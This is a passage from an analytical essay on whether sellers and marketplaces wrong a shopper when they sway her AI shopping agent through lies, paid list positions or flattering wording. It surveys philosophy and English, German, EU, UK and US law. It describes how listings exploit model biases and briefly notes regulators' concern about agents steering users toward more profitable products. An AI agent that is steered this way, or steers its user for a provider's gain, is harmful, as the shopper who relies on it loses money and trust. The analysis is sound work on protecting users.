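Two variations on the Lie case show which explanations depend on a bad result. In both, the agent buys without asking Ana. In the redundant lie, described earlier, B costs $120 and the agent would have bought it without the invented warranty. In the failed lie, B costs $143, and the agent checks with the manufacturer, finds no warranty and buys A for $130. The lie leaves Ana no worse off in either case.

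| Explanation | Redundant lie | Failed lie |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | No wrong to Ana | No wrong to Ana |
| Autonomy, as the ability to achieve her ends | No wrong to Ana | No wrong to Ana |
| Use of her practical agency (Renzo) | No wrong, as she doesn't deliberate | No wrong, as she doesn't deliberate |
| Unfair terms (Greenspan) | Wrong | Possibly a minor wrong |
| Interference with her delegate | Wrong | Possibly a minor wrong |

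The redundant lie resembles a harmless trespass. Someone who walks through Ana's house while she is out and leaves everything as he found it has still infringed her rights. Ana also received less than the seller promised, because the offer her agent accepted included a warranty. An explanation on which nothing wrong happened here is incomplete.

It is harder to say whether the failed lie wrongs Ana. Greenspan describes an administrator who gets people's agreement by approaching them, visibly agitated, just before a class. A colleague eventually sees through this and stops agreeing on the spot, but still becomes somewhat agitated himself. Greenspan thinks the administrator has violated the colleague's autonomy anyway, because he introduced a distracting influence into the colleague's deliberations. The seller, by contrast, introduced nothing into Ana's deliberations and only made her agent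 spend time checking a false claim.

Another test is whether the target could reasonably demand that the influencer stop. Gibert applies it to a chess player who picks her teeth to distract her opponent. Gibert thinks the opponent couldn't reasonably demand that she stop, though Parmer is less sure. Ana could certainly make a reasonable demand that sellers stop lying to her agent, even if it caught them every time. This suggests that the seller does wrong her slightly. If many sellers lied, her agent would also have to distrust honest claims, so even failed lies would start to harm her.

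Changes to presentation alone are different. If B's seller pays for first place and the agent would have chosen B anyway, the seller hasn't told a lie that Ana could object to. She has a complaint only if selling the position was already unfair.

### Whether Ana accepted the risk

A seller could defend himself by arguing that Ana accepted that her agent might sometimes overpay when she chose to save time by using one. Everyone knows that software makes mistakes, and she could have compared the headphones herself.

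But accepting a risk doesn't give other people permission to bring about the bad result. Someone who walks home late accepts some risk of robbery without consenting to be robbed. Consent is also selective. In Parmer's example, a host who lets a guest into the house gives up any complaint about trespass but doesn't permit the guest to destroy the host's property. By delegating, Ana plausibly gives up any complaint against a seller about her agent's ordinary errors, such as picking a pair that turns out to be uncomfortable, but she doesn't agree to let sellers lie to her agent.

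The defence works better in the Order case, especially if Ana knows that positions are for sale and that her agent tends to favour the top of a list. She might reasonably decide that keeping her evenings free is worth paying an occasional $13. Insisting that she must be a victim would be condescending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint by Sarah Skwire, who thinks that critics of advertising are too quick to suspect manipulation when poorer people make choices that the critics wouldn't make.

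But few users are likely to know this much. The effect of a phrase or a position varies widely between models and can change with an update. Even the developer of Ana's agent may not have measured the size of the risk, so Ana can't knowingly accept it.

### Whether sellers are only competing

Sellers can also argue that a market is a contest in which each side may promote its own interests. Parmer offers the most developed version of this idea, though he is discussing lawyers, negotiators and athletes. Punching someone is wrong by default, but boxers may do it because the conventions of their sport permit it. Similarly, competitive conventions can permit manipulation if they serve some common good. For example, some people argue that lawyers should be free to keep quiet about evidence that damages their case, because if they had to disclose it, they would investigate less and the court would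 end up with less evidence overall. Parmer uses this argument to show how a convention might be justified, but he doesn't endorse it.

This would excuse B's seller only if a convention covered what he did. Shoppers have long put up with much non-rational influence. Cohen mentions toothpaste that contains a white substance only to suggest cleanliness. But putting up with a practice isn't the same as accepting it, and a convention about steering agents has had little time to form. Few shoppers could accept a convention about the word "keep" when they have no idea that the word affects their agents.

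The sellers of A and B compete with each other, and Ana's agent decides between them, so the agent is more like the judge of a boxing match than one of the boxers. Even contests that allow one-sided argument usually protect whoever decides them from being misled. Parmer notes that the American Bar Association's rules prohibit lawyers from knowingly making false statements in court, and that American judges may exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury.

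The appeal to a common good also defends some sellers' tactics better than others. Competition serves shoppers when it rewards better products, so the appeal supports the test report in the Facts case but not an invented warranty. Paid positions are in between, since in Affonso's simulation the sellers' tactics helped or hurt consumers depending on how much weight the ranking gave to quality.

B's seller might reply that he can't afford to be the only one who doesn't pay for a position. Greenspan allows that manipulation can sometimes make up for an unfair starting point, as when a subordinate has no way to act openly. But if the marketplace hides products whose sellers don't pay, the marketplace is responsible for that unfairness. Ana had no part in it, yet her $13 would make up for it.

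### How to share the blame

A seller who deliberately exploits a weakness in an agent is at fault even if, as another defence points out, the developer is also to blame for building an agent that will pay extra for a cheerful phrase. The defence does hold when nobody exploits the weakness deliberately. If an alphabetical list happens to put B first and the agent overpays, the marketplace and the seller have done nothing wrong, and Ana can complain only to the developer. But when the seller exploits the weakness on purpose, he and the developer can both be fully to blame for the same loss, just as a burglar isn't excused because a locksmith sold bad locks.

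The seller may be a stranger who owes Ana little beyond honesty, but the developer offered her an agent that would choose for her, so on Greenspan's view she can complain that the developer betrayed her trust. How serious that complaint is depends on what the developer knew. The developer can test its agent for such weaknesses, which Ana is unlikely ever to do. Her complaint is strong if the developer finds a large bias and neither corrects it nor warns her, but weak if the bias appears after an update that the developer tested carefully.

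In the Lie case, the seller deserves most of the blame, and the marketplace shares it if it ignored complaints about him. In the Order case, the marketplace is more to blame than B's seller, because it created the paid position, chose what to tell shoppers, and can see sales data from every product. The seller only bought what it offered, although he is more to blame if he knew the position worked by exploiting agents. In the Frame case, the marketplace's template put the less flattering phrase on A's card, and B's seller is hardly to blame if he wrote a friendly sentence without knowing its effect. In the Prior case, B's maker deserves more blame if it hid its part in spreading the praise, and the developer is at fault if it made no effort to keep disguised advertising out of what its model learns.

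A's seller loses a sale in all five cases, but that alone doesn't wrong him, since no one has a right to a customer. Any complaint he has is that somebody broke the rules of the competition. He can make that complaint against B's seller in the Lie case. In the Order case, he has little to complain about if he could have bid for the same position. In the Frame case, his complaint is against the marketplace, which described his product in words he didn't choose.

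A rival seller can also have a complaint when Ana has lost nothing. If both pairs cost $130 and an invented warranty wins B the sale, A's seller loses that income. The consumer group's false safety warning saves Ana money at the expense of B's seller, who has done nothing wrong.

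## How law treats deceiving a machine or corrupting a representative

Suppose B's seller invents a warranty and Ana's agent buys B overnight without asking her. No human has believed the lie, so it is hard to explain under several accounts of manipulation how the seller manipulated Ana. In England, the absence of a deceived human would probably not defeat a claim for deceit, because a High Court judge accepted in 2007 that a person can commit deceit by lying to a computer.

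### Lying to a computer

The case, Renault UK v Fleetpro, concerned a scheme Fleetpro ran that let members of the British Airline Pilots Association and their immediate families buy new Renaults at a discount. According to Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*, Fleetpro placed 217 orders through the scheme in ten months, but only three came from people who qualified. Russell Thoms, Fleetpro's sole director and employee, had been passing the discounts on to internet brokers. He emailed each order to a sales executive at Renault with a code that identified the scheme. The executive printed the email, and an assistant typed the order into Renault UK's computer, which ordered the car from the parent company in France.

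It was hard to say whom Thoms had deceived at Renault. The judge, Richard Seymour, concluded that two employees had either understood what was happening or ignored the obvious. But he held that Renault UK itself received a false statement when its computer received the instruction to apply the discount. He saw no objection to this in principle, as long as the machine acts for the claimant and would have processed the transaction differently given the correct information. He also followed a 1914 decision that a liar can't defend himself by showing that his victim's agent knew the truth.

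Seymour's test fits the Lie case well. Ana's agent acts for her, and it would have picked A if B's listing had been truthful. It doesn't matter whether she read the listing herself. A seller could object that Renault's computer applied a fixed rule to a fixed code, while nobody set up Ana's agent to give warranties any particular weight. This defence is weak because a shopping agent's purpose is to compare what products offer, including their warranties.

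Renault still lost its claim for almost £700,000, because it had made a profit on every car. The factory apparently built most or all of them to order, so Renault wouldn't have sold those cars without the false orders. The legal scholar Tettenborn (2007), in *Deceit*, adds that Renault earned less on each car than on a normal sale, but couldn't prove that the buyers would otherwise have paid the normal price. The court also had no power to make Fleetpro hand over its profits, because Fleetpro wasn't a fiduciary (someone who owes another person a duty of loyalty).

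Ana's loss in the Lie case is easier to prove, because she paid $143 for B when she would otherwise have paid $130 for A. She would have Renault's problem with the redundant lie, where B costs $120 and her agent would have bought it anyway. Deceit gives her a claim only for what the lie cost her, so she might recover nothing even though the seller lied to a machine acting for her. She could perhaps try to hold him to the warranty he promised.

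### Fraud that nobody believes

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits the crime of fraud under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006* if he dishonestly makes a false representation and intends by it to gain something or to expose someone else to a loss. No loss has to occur. Under subsection (5), he can make the representation to a machine or other system that handles communications, even if no human takes part.

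The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* explain why that subsection exists. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had found it unclear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine, but thought a special provision unnecessary. The Act includes one anyway, mainly to cover cases such as a person entering a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal. The provision is worded broadly because it would be artificial to treat a false statement that only software receives differently from a false letter that never reaches a human reader.

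The gain or loss doesn't have to happen, and nobody has to believe the lie. B's seller could therefore be guilty even if Ana's agent checks with the manufacturer, finds no warranty and buys A. The law is stricter here than most explanations of why manipulation is wrong would be. But a conviction doesn't show that the seller wronged Ana, since the offence depends on what he did and intended, and she may never learn of it.

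The Act might also apply to some literally true statements, because it treats a misleading statement as false if the speaker knows that it might mislead. A false statement can also be implied. If a marketplace lists its products under the heading "Best matches" and then sells the top position, it arguably implies something false about B. Without such a heading, it is harder to say what the top position implies. The Frame case is harder still, because B's card gives the correct rate and nothing on it is false about A. The prosecution would also have to show dishonesty by the standards of ordinary honest people, and few of them would think it dishonest to write "9 out of 10 buyers keep it".

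### A human clerk in the computer's place

Germany has a separate offence of computer fraud. Its Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2013), explained that the legislature created it because ordinary fraud requires a mistake by a human being, and manipulating data processing usually doesn't cause one. The court reads the offence narrowly, so that it covers only conduct that would have been fraud if a person had been in the machine's place.

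A 2025 decision shows how much this comparison can exclude. In *Computerbetrug*, Safferling (2026) recounts that a man persuaded an 82-year-old to get into his car and told him that he needed money for his children's presents and his house. The victim, overwhelmed and intimidated, handed over his bank card and PIN, although he didn't want to give the man any money. The man withdrew €20,000 from a cash machine. A lower court convicted him of computer fraud, but the Federal Court rejected this. It compared the withdrawal with one at a bank counter, where the man would have presented a genuine card that its owner had willingly handed to him. It didn't matter for this offence that he had got the card through a trick. The court left open whether tricking the victim in the car was ordinary fraud.

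Comparing the machine to a human can also lead to a conviction. In a decision reproduced by TU Dresden, the court upheld the computer fraud conviction of someone who had used an automated court procedure to pursue a debt that didn't exist. It did so because the same conduct before a human court officer would have been deception.

In Ana's case, the comparison replaces the agent with her human assistant, Ben. A seller who lied to Ben about a warranty to get Ana's money would presumably be committing fraud, but one who paid for the top spot on the page Ben was reading, or wrote a friendly sentence about returns, would not. This is close to the moral rule that Ana should have the same protection when she delegates as she would have in person.

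The comparison works less well for a trick that affects only software. In the audit by Buecheler and colleagues, the word "keep" strongly influenced GPT-4o. If the word has no effect on Ben, putting him in the agent's place removes the influence that Ana would complain about. A true sentence isn't fraud in either case, but this difference could matter for a false sentence that would fool an agent but no person.

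The 2013 decision also shows how the law distinguishes deceiving a machine from corrupting a representative. A self-employed broker had authority to open accounts for a German bank, Postbank. Two men promised him 10% of the credit on each account he opened under a false name. The bank's software checked each customer's data and set up the account, and no employee reviewed the result. Although the broker had entered false data, the court held that he hadn't committed computer fraud, because the bank had authorised him to decide on its behalf whether to open an account. He was guilty of breach of trust, and the two men were guilty of inciting it.

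### Paying someone else's agent

English judges have long treated a secret payment to someone's agent as a wrong against the principal. In its 2025 judgment on motor finance, the Supreme Court traces this rule through cases about coal and cigars. It starts from a 1949 definition, under which a person pays a bribe in civil law if he pays the agent of someone he is dealing with, knows the recipient is that person's agent, and doesn't tell the principal.

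In the coal case, the manager of Salford's gasworks advised his employers which coal offers to accept. A merchant agreed to pay him a shilling for every ton they bought on his advice, and added the shilling to the price. Salford could recover the money from the merchant. The loss was obvious there, but not in the cigar case. A supplier sold £28,000 of cigars and cigarettes to a company and secretly gave the company's buyers 2.5%, or £700. The jury found that the prices had not been excessive and awarded the company a farthing, a quarter of a penny. On appeal, the company won the right to the whole £700.

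Romer, one of the appeal judges in that case, set out three rules. The court doesn't ask why the briber paid. It presumes that the payment influenced the agent, and nobody may dispute this. It also assumes that the bribe raised the price by at least the same amount. The principal can claim either the bribe or her actual loss, but not both.

These rules avoid the questions that make manipulation so hard to define. A court doesn't need to know whether the payment bypassed the agent's reasoning, led him into a mistake or worked at all. Judges gave the practical reason that a bribe's effect on someone's mind is almost impossible to establish. They also thought such payments tend to make agents disloyal, whatever happened in a particular case.

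The practical reason is weaker for software. Researchers can rerun a shopping agent with and without the paid position, whereas nobody can find out what Salford's manager would have recommended without his shilling. Evidence of influence can therefore be obtained in Ana's case, and a court could ask for it. It would still be unreasonable to expect Ana to produce that evidence over $13, which is a reason to keep some kind of presumption.

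### What the representative has to owe

In the motor-finance case *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the UK Supreme Court limited who can count as a bribed agent. People who buy a car on credit in Britain often get the loan through the dealer, and lenders paid dealers commissions that the customers heard little or nothing about. Three sets of customers sued the lenders, claiming among other things that the commissions were bribes. According to the court's summary, the customers had all won in the Court of Appeal, but the Supreme Court rejected the bribery claims.

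The judges refused the lenders' request to abolish the law against bribery. But they held that a secret payment is a bribe only if the recipient is a fiduciary, meaning someone who has undertaken to act with single-minded loyalty and put his own interests aside. A contractual promise to give disinterested advice isn't enough by itself. The dealers had made no undertaking of loyalty. Any customer could see that they wanted to sell cars, and they had no authority to sign a loan agreement for the customer. The judges added that offering to find the best deal isn't the same as offering to act altruistically. In the full judgment, they compared the dealer to a wine waiter, who may recommend a good bottle without owing the diner his exclusive loyalty.

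On this reasoning, the seller of B hasn't bribed anyone in the Order case. He paid the marketplace, which sells to Ana and doesn't act for her. Her agent received no money, and software can't undertake to be loyal. There is no bribe in the other four cases either, because the company behind her agent has no deal with anyone.

The result is less clear if B's seller secretly pays that company $5 for each sale. The company might argue that, like the car dealer, it has commercial interests that everyone knows about. But the dealer couldn't commit his customer to a loan, whereas Ana's agent can spend her money. The judgment also describes a fiduciary's role as exercising judgement and making discretionary decisions for someone else, which is roughly what a shopping agent does. The test is objective, so a company can take on a fiduciary duty without having thought about it.

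Whether the company owes Ana loyalty would depend largely on what it told her. If it charges her a subscription and advertises an agent that works only for her, it has come close to promising loyalty. If the agent is free and its terms explain that sellers pay commissions, it probably hasn't. A company that does owe loyalty can accept commissions only with Ana's fully informed consent, which requires disclosing all the material facts.

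One of the customers, Mr Johnson, won on a different ground. British consumer credit law lets a court intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair, even if nobody owed the borrower a duty of loyalty. Johnson's lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 25% of the amount he borrowed. The dealer's documents referred to a "select panel of lenders" but didn't mention that this lender had a right of first refusal. Johnson hadn't read the documents, which counted against him, but the court doubted that a lender could reasonably expect an unsophisticated customer to read and understand them. It awarded him the commission with interest. The credit rules don't cover headphones, but the reasoning suits the Order case because it depends on the size of the hidden payment and what the customer was told about it, not on whether anyone was disloyal.

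### The average consumer and the average agent

Rules on unfair commercial practices are the most likely to apply to a seller who tells no lies. In the European Union, whether a practice is unfair depends partly on whether it materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer, whom the EU's Court of Justice describes as "reasonably well-informed, reasonably observant and circumspect". Behavioural researchers have long complained that few real shoppers fit this description. The court has moved closer to their view and now accepts that a practice can be unfair because it exploits a cognitive bias, if that bias is likely to affect even a reasonably careful person enough to distort her decision.

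All of this assumes a human buyer. If an agent does the choosing, a court has to decide whether to judge the page by how it would affect an average person or an average AI buyer. An average person would probably not pay an extra $13 because one card said "keep" and the other said "returns", so the Frame case looks lawful by the human standard, even though the wording reliably sways some agents.

An average agent is difficult to define, however. The wording that swayed GPT-4o in the audit had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B, and an average of the two would describe neither model. The same model can also take more or fewer risks depending on its instructions. A model update might make a lawful listing unlawful even if the seller hasn't changed it.

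The software equivalent of the EU standard could still be a reasonably competent agent, because that standard was never a statistical average. Such an agent would notice that the two cards state the same rate, so the Frame case would be lawful. Ana's complaint would then be against the developer who sold her a less competent agent. If courts also allowed for the biases that competent agents have, as they now do for people, the Frame case could instead be unlawful. The claimant would need to prove the bias, and audits like those by Buecheler and colleagues could supply that proof.

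The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for legislation, avoids the problem of averages in its model rules on digital assistants. The rules would prohibit a business from designing or running its online interface in a way likely to materially distort an assistant's ability to perform its functions. The text closely follows Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which prohibits online platforms from using designs that impair people's ability to make free and informed decisions. The institute replaced "free and informed decisions" with a reference to the assistant's functions, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether software makes free decisions.

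Under this proposal, a marketplace that sells first place could be liable in the Order case if the function of Ana's agent is to find what suits her and the position materially distorts its search. The template that puts the less flattering phrase on A's card might also be covered. The Prior case mostly wouldn't be covered, because praise scattered across other people's websites isn't part of the maker's interface. The institute's rules aren't law, though the EU could include something similar in its planned Digital Fairness Act.

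Several recent EU acts already require some businesses to make important information machine-readable. Between 2026 and 2030, digital product passports will also become compulsory for various kinds of goods. A passport is a structured file on a product's materials, manufacture and repair, with more detail than most shoppers would read. The seller in the Facts case does something similar voluntarily, so it would be strange to fault him for writing his test report for agents.

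### British rules and a buyer who never looks

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits unfair commercial practices. The prohibition covers anything a trader does or fails to do in promoting or supplying a product to a consumer, so it applies to B's seller, the marketplace and the company behind the agent. The law firm CMS's *AI shopping agents* gives an example of a likely breach, in which a consumer buys something on her agent's recommendation without being told that the seller had paid the agent's provider to promote it.

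A practice of this kind is misleading if it causes the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that she wouldn't otherwise have made. If Ana approves B, she has made such a decision. If the agent buys B without asking her, her only decision was the earlier one to let it shop, which B's seller didn't influence. CMS raise the possibility of practices that trick consumers' agents and that consumers never see, but leave open how the Act would apply.

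A court would have good reason to treat the agent's purchase as Ana's decision, because she has to pay for it and because shoppers would otherwise lose legal protection whenever they delegated. But the court would still have to determine whether the practice would have changed the average consumer's decision, and in the Frame case that again raises the question of which buyer to imagine.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces these rules, interprets them broadly, giving more weight to the effect on consumers' decisions than to the technology that produced it. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) lists the risk that an agent won't be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. The CMA considers an agent likely to break the law if it steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic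 interests.

That statement is about agents that steer people, so it fits a provider with hidden incentives better than an outsider who steers someone else's honest agent. The CMA's suggested safeguards are similar, since they include training agents to disclose their affiliations and asking the user to confirm high-risk purchases. Ana's agent has no affiliations to disclose. Confirmation would help her more if the agent also had to show her A.

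The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, according to Ashurst's *Free agent*. On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the British regulators for finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use these agents.

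### American law and a right against manipulation

Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, argue that American law is designed for the same human buyer. Rules against false advertising protect people from deceptive claims, disclosure rules show them loan terms and nutrition facts, and trademarks help them recognise who made a product. All three assume that a person deliberates before buying, which may no longer be true when an agent shops.

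Bartholomew and Becher are mainly worried about large retailers whose agents favour the retailers' own products. They propose a standard label, checked by outside auditors, that would disclose which sources an agent consults, which affiliated sellers it favours and how it weighs its recommendations. They also want users to be able to move their preferences and history to a competing agent, and to switch off automation for purchases with personal or political meaning, such as gifts and boycotts. Because the technology changes quickly, they would have any such law expire after a set period unless legislators renewed it.

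A label saying that Ana's agent favours the top of a list could help her in the Order case. It would probably not cover the weakness in the Frame case. Nobody gave the word "keep" a weight on purpose, so the developer might not know there was anything to disclose unless the auditors tested for it.

A more general solution would be a legal right not to be manipulated. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues that it is time to recognise a moral right of this kind, but he is more cautious about a legal one. Manipulation is hard to define, so a general prohibition might be too vague to follow and might cover far too much. He would start by prohibiting the most egregious practices, because he sees some manipulation as similar to theft, which the law should forbid whether the thief uses force, lies or manipulation. In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022) had already argued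 that people who care most about autonomy and those who care most about welfare could both accept the moral right, for different reasons.

The comparison with theft is most convincing when the victim hasn't really agreed to pay, as in the Lie case. But The Guardian's *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025) points out that many countries already protect people against fraud and deception. A new right would therefore matter mainly where every statement is true. Of the practices in Ana's cases, the best ones to prohibit first are selling positions under a heading that promises the best match and paying for praise that looks independent. Both involve a hidden payment that a regulator can look for in a company's accounts.

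Flattering wording is a much worse candidate, because a seller has to describe his product somehow and can hardly test every sentence on every agent. A legislator could instead require developers to test their agents for such weaknesses and correct the large ones. This would protect Ana without making a judge decide how flattering a true description may be.

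## Where legitimate information ends and manipulation begins

Requiring developers to test their agents would protect Ana, but sellers and marketplaces would still not know how they should behave. A seller has to tell agents something about his headphones, or nobody will buy them. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, current frameworks can't yet reliably tell beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation apart when AI agents are involved. Five lines seem worth trying:

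- Truthfulness: an influence is legitimate if everything the influencer states is true.
- Same facts: it is legitimate if it gives the agent new facts, and not just a new order or wording.
- Openness: it is legitimate if Ana would still accept the choice after learning how the influence worked.
- Endorsement: it is legitimate if it doesn't lead to a choice that Ana would reject with good information and enough time.
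- Care: it is legitimate if the influencer was trying to help the agent choose well.

### True statements

Buecheler and colleagues adopt the first line. They acknowledge that their audit could help sellers optimise their listings as well as developers find weaknesses, and write that "the line we draw is truthfulness, not the direction of use". They also note that a sentence can be plausible without having been verified.

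Drawing the line at truthfulness has practical advantages. A seller knows whether he offers a warranty, and a marketplace can check. The line may also protect AI agents better than it protects people. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, discusses a proposal to let people question truthful AI systems, for instance by asking whether an impartial auditor would find their last statement misleading. He objects that people who see an advertisement often can't ask anything, and that unwary people won't ask the right questions. A shopping agent could ask every seller's software the same questions with almost no effort. But a product card can't answer questions, and a seller may not know why his wording works.

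The main weakness is that true statements can mislead. One of Tarsney's examples is a car manufacturer that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. B's maker does much the same in the Prior case. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that selective disclosure can change a decision even if every disclosed fact is true.

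Buecheler and colleagues' caution suggests that a true description can still be manipulative. They released their data and code but not a ready-made library of "optimized manipulative descriptions", even though every description in such a library could have been true.

### The same facts, presented differently

The second line can be stated formally. Let F be the facts that the agent reads, P their presentation (the order and wording), and C(F, P) the product it chooses. Suppose that:

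C(F, P) = A, but C(F, P′) = B

Switching from P to P′ changes the choice while F stays fixed, so the switch works by presentation alone. Language models are partly random, so it is better to compare how often the agent picks B under each presentation. In the Frame case, for example, the flattering wording would probably raise GPT-4o's rate of picking B from about 1% to at least 50%.

The economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008) use a similar idea in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, where they model a choice as depending on a set of alternatives and a frame. They define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but affects the choice. Their definition assumes that the frame is irrelevant. With a real product list, someone has to show that the order is irrelevant, because it might be evidence of quality.

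F has to mean the facts as stated, rather than the true facts about the headphones. If it meant the true facts, inventing a warranty would count as a change of presentation, because lying about B doesn't change B. But publishing an honest test report doesn't change B either, so the test would also count the seller in the Facts case as manipulative. When F means the stated facts, the seller in the Lie case changes F by adding a statement. The same-facts test therefore doesn't detect the lie, and anyone who uses it has to check for truthfulness separately.

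A positive result shows how an influence worked, but not that anyone did wrong. Suppose A's seller asks the marketplace to change "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on his card to "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", and the agent switches from B to A. The facts are the same, so the seller changed the agent's choice through presentation alone. But all he did was have his product described in the same terms as B.

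The Facts case contains another harmless change of presentation. B's seller published his report in a form that agents read easily, and the agent might have picked A if the report had been a blurry scan. Making a true report readable affects the choice, but it helps buyers. The formula also leaves out anyone's reasons, so it gives the same result whether B is first because of a payment or because of alphabetical order. To show a wrong, one would have to add who chose the presentation, why, and what Ana could fairly expect instead.

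### Telling Ana what happened

The openness line adapts Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation is covert. To apply it, we imagine telling Ana how the influence worked and consider whether she would still accept the purchase. Because the test is hypothetical, we can use it even if she never looks at what her agent buys.

Whether Ana would mind depends on what she learns. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that "hidden" could refer to the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way someone produced the influence. In the Order case, Ana might not mind hearing that B's seller paid for first place. She would probably mind hearing that her agent would otherwise have bought an equally good pair for $13 less. The second disclosure is the fairer test because it includes the effect of the payment. But the marketplace may know only about the payment,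 and would have to rerun the agent to find out the effect.

The test is whether Ana would accept the influence, so open manipulation, such as nagging, is less of a problem for it than for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk mentions companies that make a subscription so tiring to cancel that customers give up, fully aware of why. These customers don't accept the influence, even though they notice it.

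It is harder to answer Klenk's objection that, if disclosure is enough to end manipulation, the victims become responsible for spotting it. This would be especially unfair to Ana, who uses an agent partly to avoid reading notices. Telling her about a paid position also wouldn't change the agent's tendency to favour the top of a list, which would influence her next purchase in the same way.

### What Ana would endorse

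Tarsney would compare people's choices with those they would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions". A person is in these conditions if she has seen all the available information relevant to a choice and has had enough time to think, given how hard the choice is. Available information means whatever humanity has on record, for example on the public internet. She doesn't have to reason perfectly or draw the right conclusions, so researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and ask which choices they endorse.

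Tarsney defines a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the person further from what she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. In the simplest case, she would have picked option O without the statement, but the statement tends to make her pick O′. It is manipulative if, in semi-ideal conditions, she would consider O′ worse than O for someone in her actual circumstances.

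Tarsney wrote this definition for AI systems that talk to people, but here Ana's agent is being influenced. We can adapt the definition by letting the agent make the choice and Ana judge it. An influence then counts as manipulation if it tends to move the agent from O to O′ and Ana, in semi-ideal conditions, would consider O′ worse.

The strict standard Tarsney proposes for AI also seems appropriate for human sellers who try to influence AI agents. Tarsney wants a stricter standard for AI because people can cope with mild deception from one another. They expect it, and no one is far better at it than everyone else. Neither reason applies when a seller can try thousands of sentences on a model without making it more cautious.

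The endorsement line also respects Ana's own values. Tarsney rejects objective standards because they might let an AI system hide evidence about vaccine side effects to promote a justified belief that vaccines are safe. For the same reason, a seller couldn't defend steering Ana's agent towards the volume-limited headphones she had decided against.

The Facts case is awkward because whether the honest seller manipulated Ana would depend on what other people had published. If someone has published a good test of A, then Ana in semi-ideal conditions would see that A is as good as B and cheaper, so the seller would have moved her agent away from the choice she would endorse. If nobody has tested A, she would have the same incomplete evidence as her agent, and might gladly pay $13 for quality she can confirm. One solution is to ask whether complete test reports tend to improve agents' choices,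 and they probably do.

A test of endorsement can't replace a test of truthfulness either. Suppose again that a consumer group's false safety warning about B leads the agent to buy A. Ana would endorse A in semi-ideal conditions, so the warning isn't manipulative by this standard. Under Tarsney's separate definition of deception, which compares a person's beliefs with those she would endorse, the warning would be deceptive if Ana read it.

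Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single AI system this way would take thousands of hours of human work, because researchers need people's choices before the influence, after it and in semi-ideal conditions. With a shopping agent, software can supply the first two, so people are needed only for the third. A panel of informed shoppers might be enough for a common product.

### Whether the influencer tried to help

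One way to draw the line is by whether the seller cares about informing the agent. This is close to Klenk's view that manipulators choose their methods for some purpose other than revealing reasons. The test can't require sellers to be selfless, since they all want the sale. A reasonable version lets a seller want the sale as long as he chooses his words to inform the agent.

"Helping the agent choose well" must also mean helping it respond to good reasons, not just pushing it towards the right product. Otherwise the consumer group could lie to the agent and still pass the test, as long as it meant well.

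### Why the tests disagree

The table applies the five tests to the original cases. "Fails" means that the influence is over the line.

| Case | Truthfulness | Same facts | Openness | Endorsement | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Passes, unless the list promises something else | Fails, unless the order is evidence | Fails, unless Ana accepts paid positions | Fails | Fails |
| Frame | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails if the seller chose the wording only because it sells |
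| Prior | Passes | Passes | Fails if the maker hid its role | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Facts | Passes | Passes | Passes | Depends on what is known about A | Passes if the seller meant to inform |
| Lie | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The truthfulness test and the same-facts test give opposite results in three cases. In the Order and Frame cases, every statement is true, but the agent's choice changes without any new facts. In the Lie case, the choice changes because of a new but false claim. Using both tests would cover all three cases but would still clear B's maker in the Prior case, who supplies new, true facts and leaves out the inconvenient ones.

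Openness and endorsement can cover the Prior case because they take Ana's reaction into account. If she learned that the maker had paid people to praise B on forums, she would probably want a second look. She might not mind if the praise had appeared on the maker's own website. In semi-ideal conditions, she would also have read the complaints about B's ear pads. Because her reaction matters, the result can vary between shoppers. Someone who considers $13 a fair price for never thinking about headphones might accept the paid position.

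The care test can give different results for two sellers who publish the same sentence with different motives. Those motives matter when deciding whom to trust or blame, but a developer can't use them to protect Ana, because the agent reads the same words either way.

Openness comes closest of the five to what most people would probably say about these cases. By that standard, the honest seller is not manipulating, the liar is, and the Order case depends on what Ana has accepted.

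### Something has to come first

A marketplace could defend the Order case like this:

1. Every list has to put some product first.
2. If agents favour whatever comes first, every list will favour some product.
3. Nobody does wrong by causing an effect that was unavoidable.
4. Therefore, the marketplace does nothing wrong by putting B first.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The marketplace can't avoid having some effect, but it is responsible for the particular effect it chose, just as the passenger was responsible for bumping his rival off the crowded subway train. Cohen similarly says that a speaker manipulates his listener if he names an option first because he knows this makes the listener more likely to choose it.

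The second premise is also weaker for software than for people. A cafeteria can't show each diner every possible layout, but an agent can read the same list several times in different orders. With two products, it can read both orders, and if its choice changes, it can ignore the result and go by price. Eight products have 40,320 possible orders, but the agent needs only eight of them to put every product in every place once, so that no product gains overall from coming first. The agent can therefore avoid the effect with some extra computation.

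### When the order is evidence

Shuffling a list destroys any information in its order. Suppose a marketplace ranks products by customer satisfaction, and the better of two products comes first 80% of the time. The agent can then learn something from the order that isn't on the product cards, so changing the order changes more than the presentation.

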